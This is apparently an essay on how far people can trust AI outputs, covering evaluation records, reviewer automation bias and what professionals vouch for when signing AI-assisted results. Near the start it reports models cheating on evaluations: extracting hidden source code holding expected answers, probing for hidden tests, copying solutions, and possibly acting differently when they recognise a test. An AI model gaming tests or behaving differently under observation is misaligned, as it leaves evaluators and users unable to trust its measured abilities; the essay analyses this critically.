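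The rule assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones, which is largely what Duede doubted about records of past accuracy.

It also assumes that the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never fails when it does. Only about 30 of 300 clean trials then tell the tester anything, and the limit on the failure rate in real use rises from 1% to about 10%. In general, if the system recognises a share *r* of the tests, the limit becomes

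3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)).

As *r* approaches 1, the record becomes worthless, however long it is. Testers can sometimes estimate *r* from a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

### How records go wrong

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark it.

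| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. METR had to rely on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. UK AISI also reported cheating in its own tests in July 2026.

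The marking can be wrong even when the model doesn't cheat. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects, and a program marks their work. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* as a replacement for an older test whose problems had leaked into training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit combining AI agents with human judgement had found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, had put the number at 249.

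Some of these tasks made models look worse than they were, because the instructions left out something the marking program required or the program rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. Others made models look better than they were, because the program accepted incomplete work.

The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means passing about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Lenient marking can't explain all of them, since the engineers listed it as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. A model might pass some of the others by guessing what the marking program required or by having seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis,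 had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI has an interest here too, because a company benefits if a task its models fail turns out to be unfair. But it also reported the lenient marking, which had made its models look better, and it had to retract its own advice.

Testers can reduce some of these problems by keeping their questions secret. ARC Prize does this, and requires companies not to store the questions it sends to their models. It still expects some questions to leak over time, so it writes a new version of the test roughly every year. Secrecy doesn't help with a badly written question.

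### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that Goldman's tests pick out signs of reliable experts, but he denies that novices who are really at a loss can use the tests to decide whom to trust. Expertise in how viruses evolve doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Philosophers call experts who make judgments in other people's fields epistemic trespassers. Levy argues that if even experts are unreliable outside their own field, a novice who tries to settle a dispute among experts will hardly do better.

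His example for track records is a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Finding that out would require comparing many drivers and mechanics. If we rely on other experts to appraise an expert, we still have to decide which appraisers to trust. In long disputes, each side also accuses the other of having been bought.

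He thinks people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the people it gives degrees to. Climate sceptics do the same with the institutions they trust, so reminding them to check credentials won't change their minds.

Much of the evidence on AI supports him. OpenAI knows as much about testing language models as anyone, yet it recommended a test that, five months later, it found to be badly broken. A homeowner who saw a score of 80% would have had no chance of noticing the test's flaws. Choosing between METR's three time horizons requires a good understanding of what each would mean. It is also easy to miss the difference between a report that a company can veto and one from which it can silently withdraw. A homeowner who relies on UK AISI is probably extending to it their trust in the British government.

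Levy also mentions, to illustrate Goldman's view, that he can easily tell when ChatGPT breaks down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That kind of failure now seems less important than a fluent but false diagnosis of a crack, which looks the same as a true one.

Levy's argument is weaker elsewhere. He suggests that where a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That may be true of climate science, but developers release new AI models every few months, and nobody has had time to use the record of a model that came out last week. Some checks also take no expertise. The homeowner can find out who pays an evaluator, or ask a chatbot about the crack twice, mentioning a different hoped-for answer each time. If the verdict changes to match the hint, the homeowner has learned not to rely on it, but a verdict that stays the same shows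 much less, because a chatbot can be consistently wrong. A novice's own tests can therefore give good reason to distrust an AI system, but Levy is right about the harder problem of finding good reason to rely on one, since the tests provide only weak evidence for that.

### Leaving it to institutions

Levy concludes that societies should stop expecting novices to solve the problem and should ensure that the signs people use to judge reliability are accurate. He compares this to the growth of trade. Once people began to buy from strangers in distant cities, they could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules took its place. He admits that similar institutions for knowledge could give governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

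Such institutions are at an early stage for AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that leading AI companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with independent auditors. Testing before release is also voluntary in Britain, though eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the minister responsible has not ruled out a law requiring it.

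Legal powers would give the institutions access to AI systems, but the institutions would still need a reliable way to test them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from test results about how an AI will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to test even the simplest AI systems well. Levy's proposal would therefore give the job of testing AI to people who are better able to do it but can't yet do all of it.

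Evaluators could probably test chatbots on cracked walls, a much narrower subject than the behaviour of AI systems in general. A professional body of surveyors could photograph several hundred cracks, wait until engineers had established the causes, and publish how often each chatbot was right, with and without a hint from the user. It would have to repeat the test for every new model, and somebody who doesn't sell chatbots or foundation work would have to pay for it.

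## Whether human reviewers catch an AI's errors

A homeowner who can't judge a chatbot may prefer a diagnosis that an engineer has signed, even if the engineer got it from the same chatbot. The signature is reassuring partly because the homeowner assumes the engineer would have noticed a mistake. Since 2025, several research groups have tested that assumption, mostly with doctors.

### How much a review adds

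Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 results and 95% of them are correct. A reviewer approves or rejects each one and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct results. The reliability of the approved results then depends on how many of the 500 errors the reviewer catches.

| Errors caught | Correct results approved | Errors approved | Approved results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9,025 | 200 | 97.8% |
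| 10% | 9,025 | 450 | 95.3% |
| 5% | 9,025 | 475 | 95.0% |

If 5% of an AI's results are wrong and a reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones, catching 60% of the errors lowers the error rate among accepted results to 2.2%. Catching 10% hardly changes the rate. A reviewer who catches only 5% of the errors rejects correct and wrong results equally often, and might as well reject them at random.

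Being stricter doesn't help by itself. Someone who rejects a random 30% of results catches 30% of the errors, but the results that pass are still only 95% right. The odds that an approved result is right are the odds before the review multiplied by

(share of right results approved) / (share of wrong results approved).

For the first reviewer, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the odds from 19:1 to about 45:1.

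This reviewer also rejects 475 correct results to catch 300 errors. If the system were right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would reject 495 correct results and catch only 60 errors. Reviewers who find that most of their objections are unfounded have some reason to object less often, so review may become weaker as the system improves.

### Accepting wrong advice

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, compared with about 80% when it was right.

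*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to test whether chatbots have a similar effect. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

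*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors offered unaltered chatbot advice with doctors offered advice that had errors planted in three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the doctors' first choice was right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases.

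The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but no group in the trial worked without AI. The doctors who saw planted errors may have done worse because the errors misled them, or because they lacked the good advice the others had. Misleading advice probably played a part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below baseline.

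### Rejecting right advice

The opposite failure gets less attention, although it can do more damage. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with a program that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the program's answers and could change their own. The program's errors were genuine mistakes rather than ones planted for the study.

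The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The interesting cases are those in which only the doctor or only the program was right at first.

| | Program right, doctor wrong at first | Program wrong, doctor right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finished with the right answer | 110 | 31 |
| Doctor finished with a wrong answer | 61 | 17 |
| Total | 171 | 48 |

Doctors rejected correct advice in 36% of the cases where they needed it, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the program was wrong. Because the program was right far more often than it was wrong, doctors missed 61 correct answers by rejecting correct advice and lost 17 by accepting wrong advice. The published counts imply that the program alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by always following it, as the argument for preemption predicts.

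The same counts give a rough idea of how reliable the program's answers would have been once these doctors had approved them. The program was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctor still finished with the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. When the doctor finished by agreeing with the program, the answer was right at least 90% of the time, only slightly better than the program's 87.5% without review.

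### How expertise changes the two failures

Expertise partly protects people against wrong advice. In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the figure for inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a larger difference among radiology residents, with the odds of automation bias about eleven times lower for those with more training. Only 20 residents took part, so the true difference could be much smaller.

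Experts seem less likely to accept correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely than others to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the paper's online experiment, 455 people made personal finance decisions with help from an AI whose advice was always sound. When the AI advised on every decision, the 30% of participants who rated their own expertise highest accepted 38% of its final recommendations, while the rest accepted 73%.

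Some of those refusals were harmless because each question had two good answers, and the AI sometimes recommended the one the person hadn't chosen. But the self-rated experts also became less willing to accept advice when their own answer was poor, with acceptance falling from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. They were experts only by their own estimate, so feeling like an expert may be enough to make someone dismiss good advice.

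A hospital that has its most senior doctor review the AI's results may therefore approve fewer errors but reject more correct results. Suppose this doctor catches 80% of the errors in the first example but also rejects 20% of the correct results. The approved results would be 98.7% right, but someone would have to redo the 1,900 correct results that the doctor rejected.

### Whether explanations help

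An explanation should help reviewers catch errors by giving them something to check. Chanda's team asked the doctors to judge whether the program's sources supported its answer, whether or not they agreed with it. When the doctor had been wrong and the program was right, doctors adopted the program's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When the doctor had been right and the program was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

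The doctors had some reason to be impressed by a supporting source, since the program was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who gave ratings saw such support, and on 66% of the others. But a genuine source can support a wrong answer, for example because it is out of date. These percentages also come from small numbers, and the study did not assign the doctors to see good or bad sources. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

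In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, and an AI then recommended an answer. Students were randomly assigned to get either a one-line message with only the AI's answer or a conversation in which the AI argued for it. On the last question, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to students who had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% confident. Of the students who got the message, 17% switched to the AI's answer, compared with 42% of those who had the conversation.

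Conversation did help students tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. In two earlier experiments, when students felt sure of an answer, the AI's first attempt to change their minds succeeded 84% of the time when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong. When students were unsure, they accepted true and false answers about equally often. One-line messages were no more persuasive when they were true. The researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot might mislead people less.

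These findings suggest that explanations make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and help them catch errors mainly when they already know something about the question. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with similar results. Biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

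Warning reviewers about particular answers may work better than giving them reasons for those answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

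The result is less encouraging than it looks because the traffic light came from the average judgement of three other language models. Those models have no special tendency to make an error that a researcher has planted. But language models often make the same real errors, and the light might then be green when it should be red. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

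### Whether people treat AI as an instrument or an adviser

People can learn how far to rely on an unfamiliar gauge by comparing its readings with the facts. The students in Jones's experiment did something similar when they saw the correct answer after each question. On the last question, a conversational AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. For an AI that sent one-line messages, the figures were 25% and 6%. The AI's record made a large difference in both formats, as one would expect if the students were learning how reliable its answers were.

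Without feedback, the students didn't learn this. The conversational AI that had always been wrong then persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students relied heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. Participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human advisers' advice 65% of the time. A good record also increased reliance on the AI more than reliance on the humans. But the human advisers were other participants, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer an AI to a doctor or an engineer.

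People advised by a human expert with AI assistance seem to judge mainly the human. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, then either found the mistake in a rule book or learned of it from an AI. The final schedule was always correct. Participants gave lower trust ratings to advisers who had made a mistake, but they did not give the AI higher ratings for catching it.

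A follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found the same penalty for human error among 166 people who watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. Participants also rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone (5.7 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). The AI made no mistakes in either study, so neither shows whom people would blame if it made one.

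People therefore seem to treat an AI partly as a gauge, whose reliability they can learn, and partly as an adviser, whose arguments sway them. When a human expert relays the AI's advice to them, a mistake lowers their opinion of the expert rather than of the AI.

Participants thought less of the adviser because they saw the mistake. But when a reviewer approves everything, any mistakes stay hidden until something goes wrong. Until then, a client who relies on the reviewer's signature can't tell this reviewer from a careful one.

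### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system could make the reviewer's job easier by not answering when it is likely to be wrong. In the finance experiment, about half of the participants used a system that sometimes withheld advice. They read that it would give advice when it judged that its advice would help, and on two of the first six decisions they saw only "No advice available." All participants received advice on the last two decisions.

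The self-rated experts accepted that advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those whose AI had always answered. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower when the AI had sometimes not answered (68% against 73%), but this could be chance. The experts also reported less mental effort, though the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The experts seem to have been less likely to lose patience with the advice when the AI did not always give it.

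Accepting more advice was beneficial in this experiment because the AI was never wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose at random when it would give no advice, so the absence of advice carried no information about its accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice helps people catch its errors, and experts who become more willing to accept advice might catch fewer.

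A system that declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong could still do a lot of good. Suppose the system in the first example declines 500 of its 10,000 questions, and would have been wrong on 250 of those 500. Of the 9,500 answers it gives, 97.4% are right before anyone reviews them. That is nearly as good as a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, although people would have to answer the 500 declined questions themselves.

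Reviewers should also be able to decline to judge when they don't know the answer. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### From experiments to professional practice

Professional reviewers might do better than these participants. They can order another test, question the patient or call a colleague, and they may lose their licence if they approve something dangerous. The cases in *Trust or Verify?* were fictitious, so no patient could be harmed, and participants were allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes for each. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured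 tasks, in which the doctor doesn't have to gather information during a consultation.

There are also reasons to expect professionals to do worse. In the trials with planted errors, half of the cases contained an error, whereas a system that is right 95% of the time makes one error in 20 results. It is probably harder to stay alert for errors that rare. Many participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which a reviewer with a stack of finished reports may not do. And professionals often lack the feedback that the students needed to learn.

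*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, gives a more hopeful result. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot were not just copying its assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written on their own, so this is only weak evidence that they would have caught its mistakes.

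An organisation could measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in the AI output they check and removing any they approve before anyone acts on them. A precise estimate would need many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which covers both poor and very good reviewers. With 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the mistakes the system makes, including those that come with a convincing source.

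## What a person claims by signing an AI result

A hospital could measure how many of an AI's errors its radiologists catch, but the family doctor who receives a report usually has only the radiologist's signature to rely on. A signatory vouches for a result to others by putting their name to it. What they vouch for differs between professions, and the reader can't tell what it is from the signature alone.

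Suppose an AI system reads a CT scan of a patient's chest. It marks a nodule (a small lump) 9 millimetres across in the right lung, and estimates that the patient has a 12% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. Some research systems make this kind of prediction from a scan alone. The radiologist can find the nodule and measure it, but she can't tell from the scan whether the chance of cancer is 12% or 2%. She has to sign a report that contains both results.

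### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think that a signature like hers has to serve two purposes that may be incompatible. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action for which other people can hold the speaker responsible. The speaker commits to defending the claim with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some of these commitments concern what the speaker does. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them.

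Sparrow and Flenady combine this with the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. If so, a machine can't assert anything either, and its output can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for it. If nobody does, the 12% is worthless as evidence. But if the hospital makes the radiologist responsible for a figure she can't verify, it may be holding her to a claim that she never made and could not defend. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the testimony gap, by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that other philosophers find when a machine causes harm and nobody controlled it.

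They think few people have noticed the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine before others use it. When a radiologist seems to rely on a scanner, she is really relying on the people who built and certified it.

People who vouch for a machine don't have to explain how it works. According to Sparrow and Flenady, it may be enough that they have seen it work reliably over time and that their peers consider their judgement sound. They usually also need some way to tell whether the machine is working properly. If somebody challenges the result, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. To justify the claim, the people who vouched for the machine have to give reasons for relying on it.

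### Whether outputs need a voucher

A defender of the instrument view should hold that an output can have value even if nobody accepts responsibility for it. Brandom himself gives an example, a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot asserts anything and compares it to a measuring instrument. But he allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Similarly, a tree's rings are evidence of its age even though nobody takes responsibility for them.

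Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can watch a machine's outputs, conclude that they track something and form beliefs on that basis. They add that the person is then responsible for those beliefs. That is true, but responsibility isn't what justifies them. A radiologist who had followed thousands of patients and found the estimates accurate would have good reason to believe the 12%, even if she refused to take responsibility for it.

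Their claim is more convincing for people who have not tested the machine, which is nearly everyone. The family doctor can't know that the estimates are accurate unless somebody says so, which is ordinary human testimony. A more modest version of the claim is that an output is no use as evidence to someone who has neither tested the system nor heard about it from people who have. A defender of the instrument view can accept this, since on Goldberg's account people who use thermometers already depend on the people who make them.

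An assurance theorist can agree that the AI has not testified, while someone who follows Lackey will say that the family doctor can learn from a reliable estimate even if nobody takes responsibility for it.

On any of these views, it is harder to avoid the worry about holding the radiologist to a claim she never made. Even if the estimate counts as testimony in some weaker sense, the AI can't take the blame for it, so the family doctor will turn to the radiologist. Unlike a messenger, she can't send a doubtful listener back to a person who made the claim.

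Part of the problem is a misunderstanding that people could prevent. The hospital treats the radiologist unfairly if it takes her signature to mean that she knows the risk is 12%, when she could honestly claim only that a well-tested system produced the figure. The family doctor may be misled in the same way. Professions already use signatures, or something close to them, to make at least four different claims:

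| Claim | Rule or practice |
|---|---|
| "I know this myself" | Engineers' seals |
| "A competent source told me and I had grounds to believe it" | Audit standards on the use of specialists |
| "This came from a process shown to be reliable" | A proposed American rule on AI evidence |
| "I will answer for it if it is wrong" | Authorship rules in medical journals; sanctions on lawyers |

### Claiming to know

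American states license engineers, who put a seal on plans for structures such as bridges. Engineers may seal only work that they are competent to do and that they either did themselves or had "responsible charge" of. Many states base their laws on a model law that defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. Junior colleagues can do many of the calculations, and software has done them for decades. But the engineer who seals the plans must have made or approved the important decisions and be able to defend them.

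The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied this idea to AI. In one case, an engineer used AI to draft plans that left out required safety features, and gave them only a cursory review. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI.

To sign for the nodule in this sense, the radiologist has to find it on the scan, make sure it isn't a blood vessel seen end-on, measure it and compare it with any earlier scans. If she does, the AI has only told her where to look, and her claim is honest even if the AI is often wrong. Signing this way assumes almost nothing about AI. It resembles using AI to suggest hypotheses, which Duede and Koskinen both consider harmless. Her opinion may be less independent than she thinks, though, because wrong suggestions can sway even experienced radiologists. A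 careful hospital might have her read the scan before showing her the AI's mark.

She can't sign for the 12% in this sense, however careful she is. Even for the nodule, "I know this myself" is not quite literally true, since she depends on the physicists and engineers behind the scanner. A profession treats some kinds of dependence as so well established that a signatory need not mention them. Radiologists treat their dependence on CT scanners this way, but dependence on a new system's cancer predictions is not yet so well established.

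A recent American trial shows how such a signature can lose its value. 3M had hired an engineer as an expert witness in a case about a 2020 explosion at a Houston factory. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's article *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), the engineer's side handed over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during pre-trial questioning, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyers told the jury that AI had written 90% of the report he signed. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M, though it is impossible to tell how much the chat history mattered.

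The 90% figure, if correct, is the less serious of the two points. An engineer can honestly sign sentences that a machine drafted if they express conclusions the engineer reached and can defend. Asking for a particular conclusion is worse, because it gives readers a reason to doubt that the engineer's own analysis led to it. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that in a separate case in Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over its expert's AI prompts because they were part of the expert's method. That order is on hold until a more senior judge reviews it. The magistrate's reasoning is sensible, because it is hard to assess whether someone knows something without finding out how they came to know it.

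### Passing on a source's word

Auditors regularly sign for things they can't verify. An auditor who signs an opinion on a mining company's accounts may not know how to estimate the amount of ore in the ground, so they use a geologist's estimate. ISA 620 is the international auditing standard for relying on experts in this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States, has its own standard, AS 1210, for specialists whom the auditor engages from outside.

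Both standards require the auditor to assess whether the geologist is competent and objective, which includes looking for ties to the mining company. The auditor doesn't have to become a geologist, but must understand enough about the subject to specify the work and judge whether it is adequate. This means examining the data, methods and main assumptions, and checking whether the result fits the other evidence. Hardwig thought a layperson's reasons for believing an expert depend on the expert's competence and honesty, and these standards give auditors a procedure for applying that idea.

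Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, even when it relies on the geologist's work. Unless the law requires it, the auditor must not mention a specialist's work in a report that approves the accounts without reservation. So readers of the signed report usually can't tell which parts rely on a specialist, and they have to assume that the auditor made the required checks.

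The radiologist could sign in this way after asking a colleague who specialises in lung cancer. Lackey's oncologist case suggests the radiologist shouldn't state the result flatly if the colleague gave her no details. But doctors and scientists constantly report things they know only from colleagues, and it would be hard to run a hospital otherwise. The audit standards suggest a reasonable compromise. A professional can sign on a specialist's word, but only after learning enough to judge whether the specialist's work is adequate.

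It is more doubtful that the AI can take the specialist's place. ISA 620 defines an expert as an individual or organisation, and AS 1210 defines a specialist as a person or firm, so an AI system meets neither definition. This may be an accident of wording, and an AI might still meet the standards' other requirements. Its competence can be tested. Testers can also look for something like a lack of objectivity, for example by checking whether a system overestimates risk when its maker also sells follow-up scans. The radiologist can check whether the result fits the other evidence. For example, a 12% risk is much more plausible for a heavy smoker of 70 than for a non-smoker of 35.

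Methods and assumptions pose the greatest difficulty. The geologist can say which drilling samples she left out and why, and the auditor can ask whether that was reasonable. The system in this example outputs only a number. A chatbot can also give an explanation, but it may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

The radiologist could instead treat the company that made the system as the specialist. Its staff can answer questions about how they trained and tested the system, and she can look into their competence and interests. But they have never seen this patient's scan, so they can tell her how well the system generally performs, not that this patient's risk is 12%. If she signs for the estimate because "a competent source told me", she is therefore assuming that the AI can testify, or at least be an authority. Someone who regards the AI as an instrument should want her to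 claim something else.

### Vouching for a process

She could claim that the estimate came from a process that has been reliable for patients like this one. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence American federal courts may admit, is the closest thing to a rule based on this claim. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert witness may give an opinion only if the judge finds that it probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This covers AI that an expert uses, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard.

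The drafters had in mind a case close to the radiologist's. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that their example was an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, which concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The rule as first proposed exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. This exemption fits the instrument view fairly well, if one adds that new and complicated instruments must be shown to be reliable in a way that thermometers no longer need to be.

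The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, revised the proposal in May 2026. In the new version, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee's draft note suggests what judges should consider, and a radiologist could ask much the same about the 12%:

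- Do the training data represent patients like this one?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- Does the system keep records that would let somebody reproduce or audit the estimate?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it?
- Is there enough information about how and why it works?

Validating a system that outputs probabilities takes many patients, because one patient's outcome can't show that an estimate of 12% was wrong. Suppose testers collect 1,000 old scans for which the system estimates a 12% risk of lung cancer within six years. The scans were not in the training data, and the testers know the patients' later health. If the estimates are accurate, about 120 of these patients should have developed lung cancer within six years, and chance would rarely take the number outside 100 to 140. If only 60 did, the system's estimate is about twice the true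 risk. With 50 scans, anything from about 2 to 10 cases would be unsurprising, so a radiologist's memory of past patients is almost useless for checking the estimates.

If good studies of this kind exist, a radiologist who can't verify the estimate can still honestly sign for the process. In her statement, she would have to name the system and its version, specify which patients it had been tested in, and present the 12% as the system's estimate, not her own.

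The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says in its draft note that if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert may be able to overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This is close to Durán and Formanek's view that evidence from outside an opaque process can establish its reliability. The committee still distinguishes an AI from an expert, because nobody can cross-examine an AI. It suggests that judges consider warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

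Few radiologists could assess a validation study of an AI system in depth. In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor describe an argument by Federica Russo and colleagues that people without the expertise to check a system's reliability directly have to consider whether its makers designed it with care, and whether the makers' incentives and values favour reliability. So even a claim about a process usually depends on trusting people.

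### The dispute over Rule 707

Lawyers disagree about AI evidence in much the same way as philosophers disagree about AI testimony. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), one lawyer's response to the proposal, objects that the rule rests on a mistake because AI outputs are machine-generated information and "do not constitute testimony". This is the instrument view, but it doesn't follow that the rule is mistaken. A court can ask for proof that an instrument works without treating it as a witness, and borrowing the standard for experts is one way to do so.

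Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would treat AI more like a speaker (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer that the defendant was guilty, the hearsay rule would generally keep the remark out, because witnesses usually can't repeat what someone else told them as proof that it is true. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, though some would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is.

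The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI can't undergo. But courts already admit some statements by people who have died and can't be questioned, which weakens this objection. Bellin can also, like Bell, treat an AI as a speaker where the comparison is useful, without showing that it testifies in the full sense. However, an exception designed for human speakers may be a poor guide to an AI's reliability. Courts have traditionally admitted a dying person's statement about the cause of their death partly because they assumed people who expect to die have little reason to lie, and nothing similar applies to the 12%.

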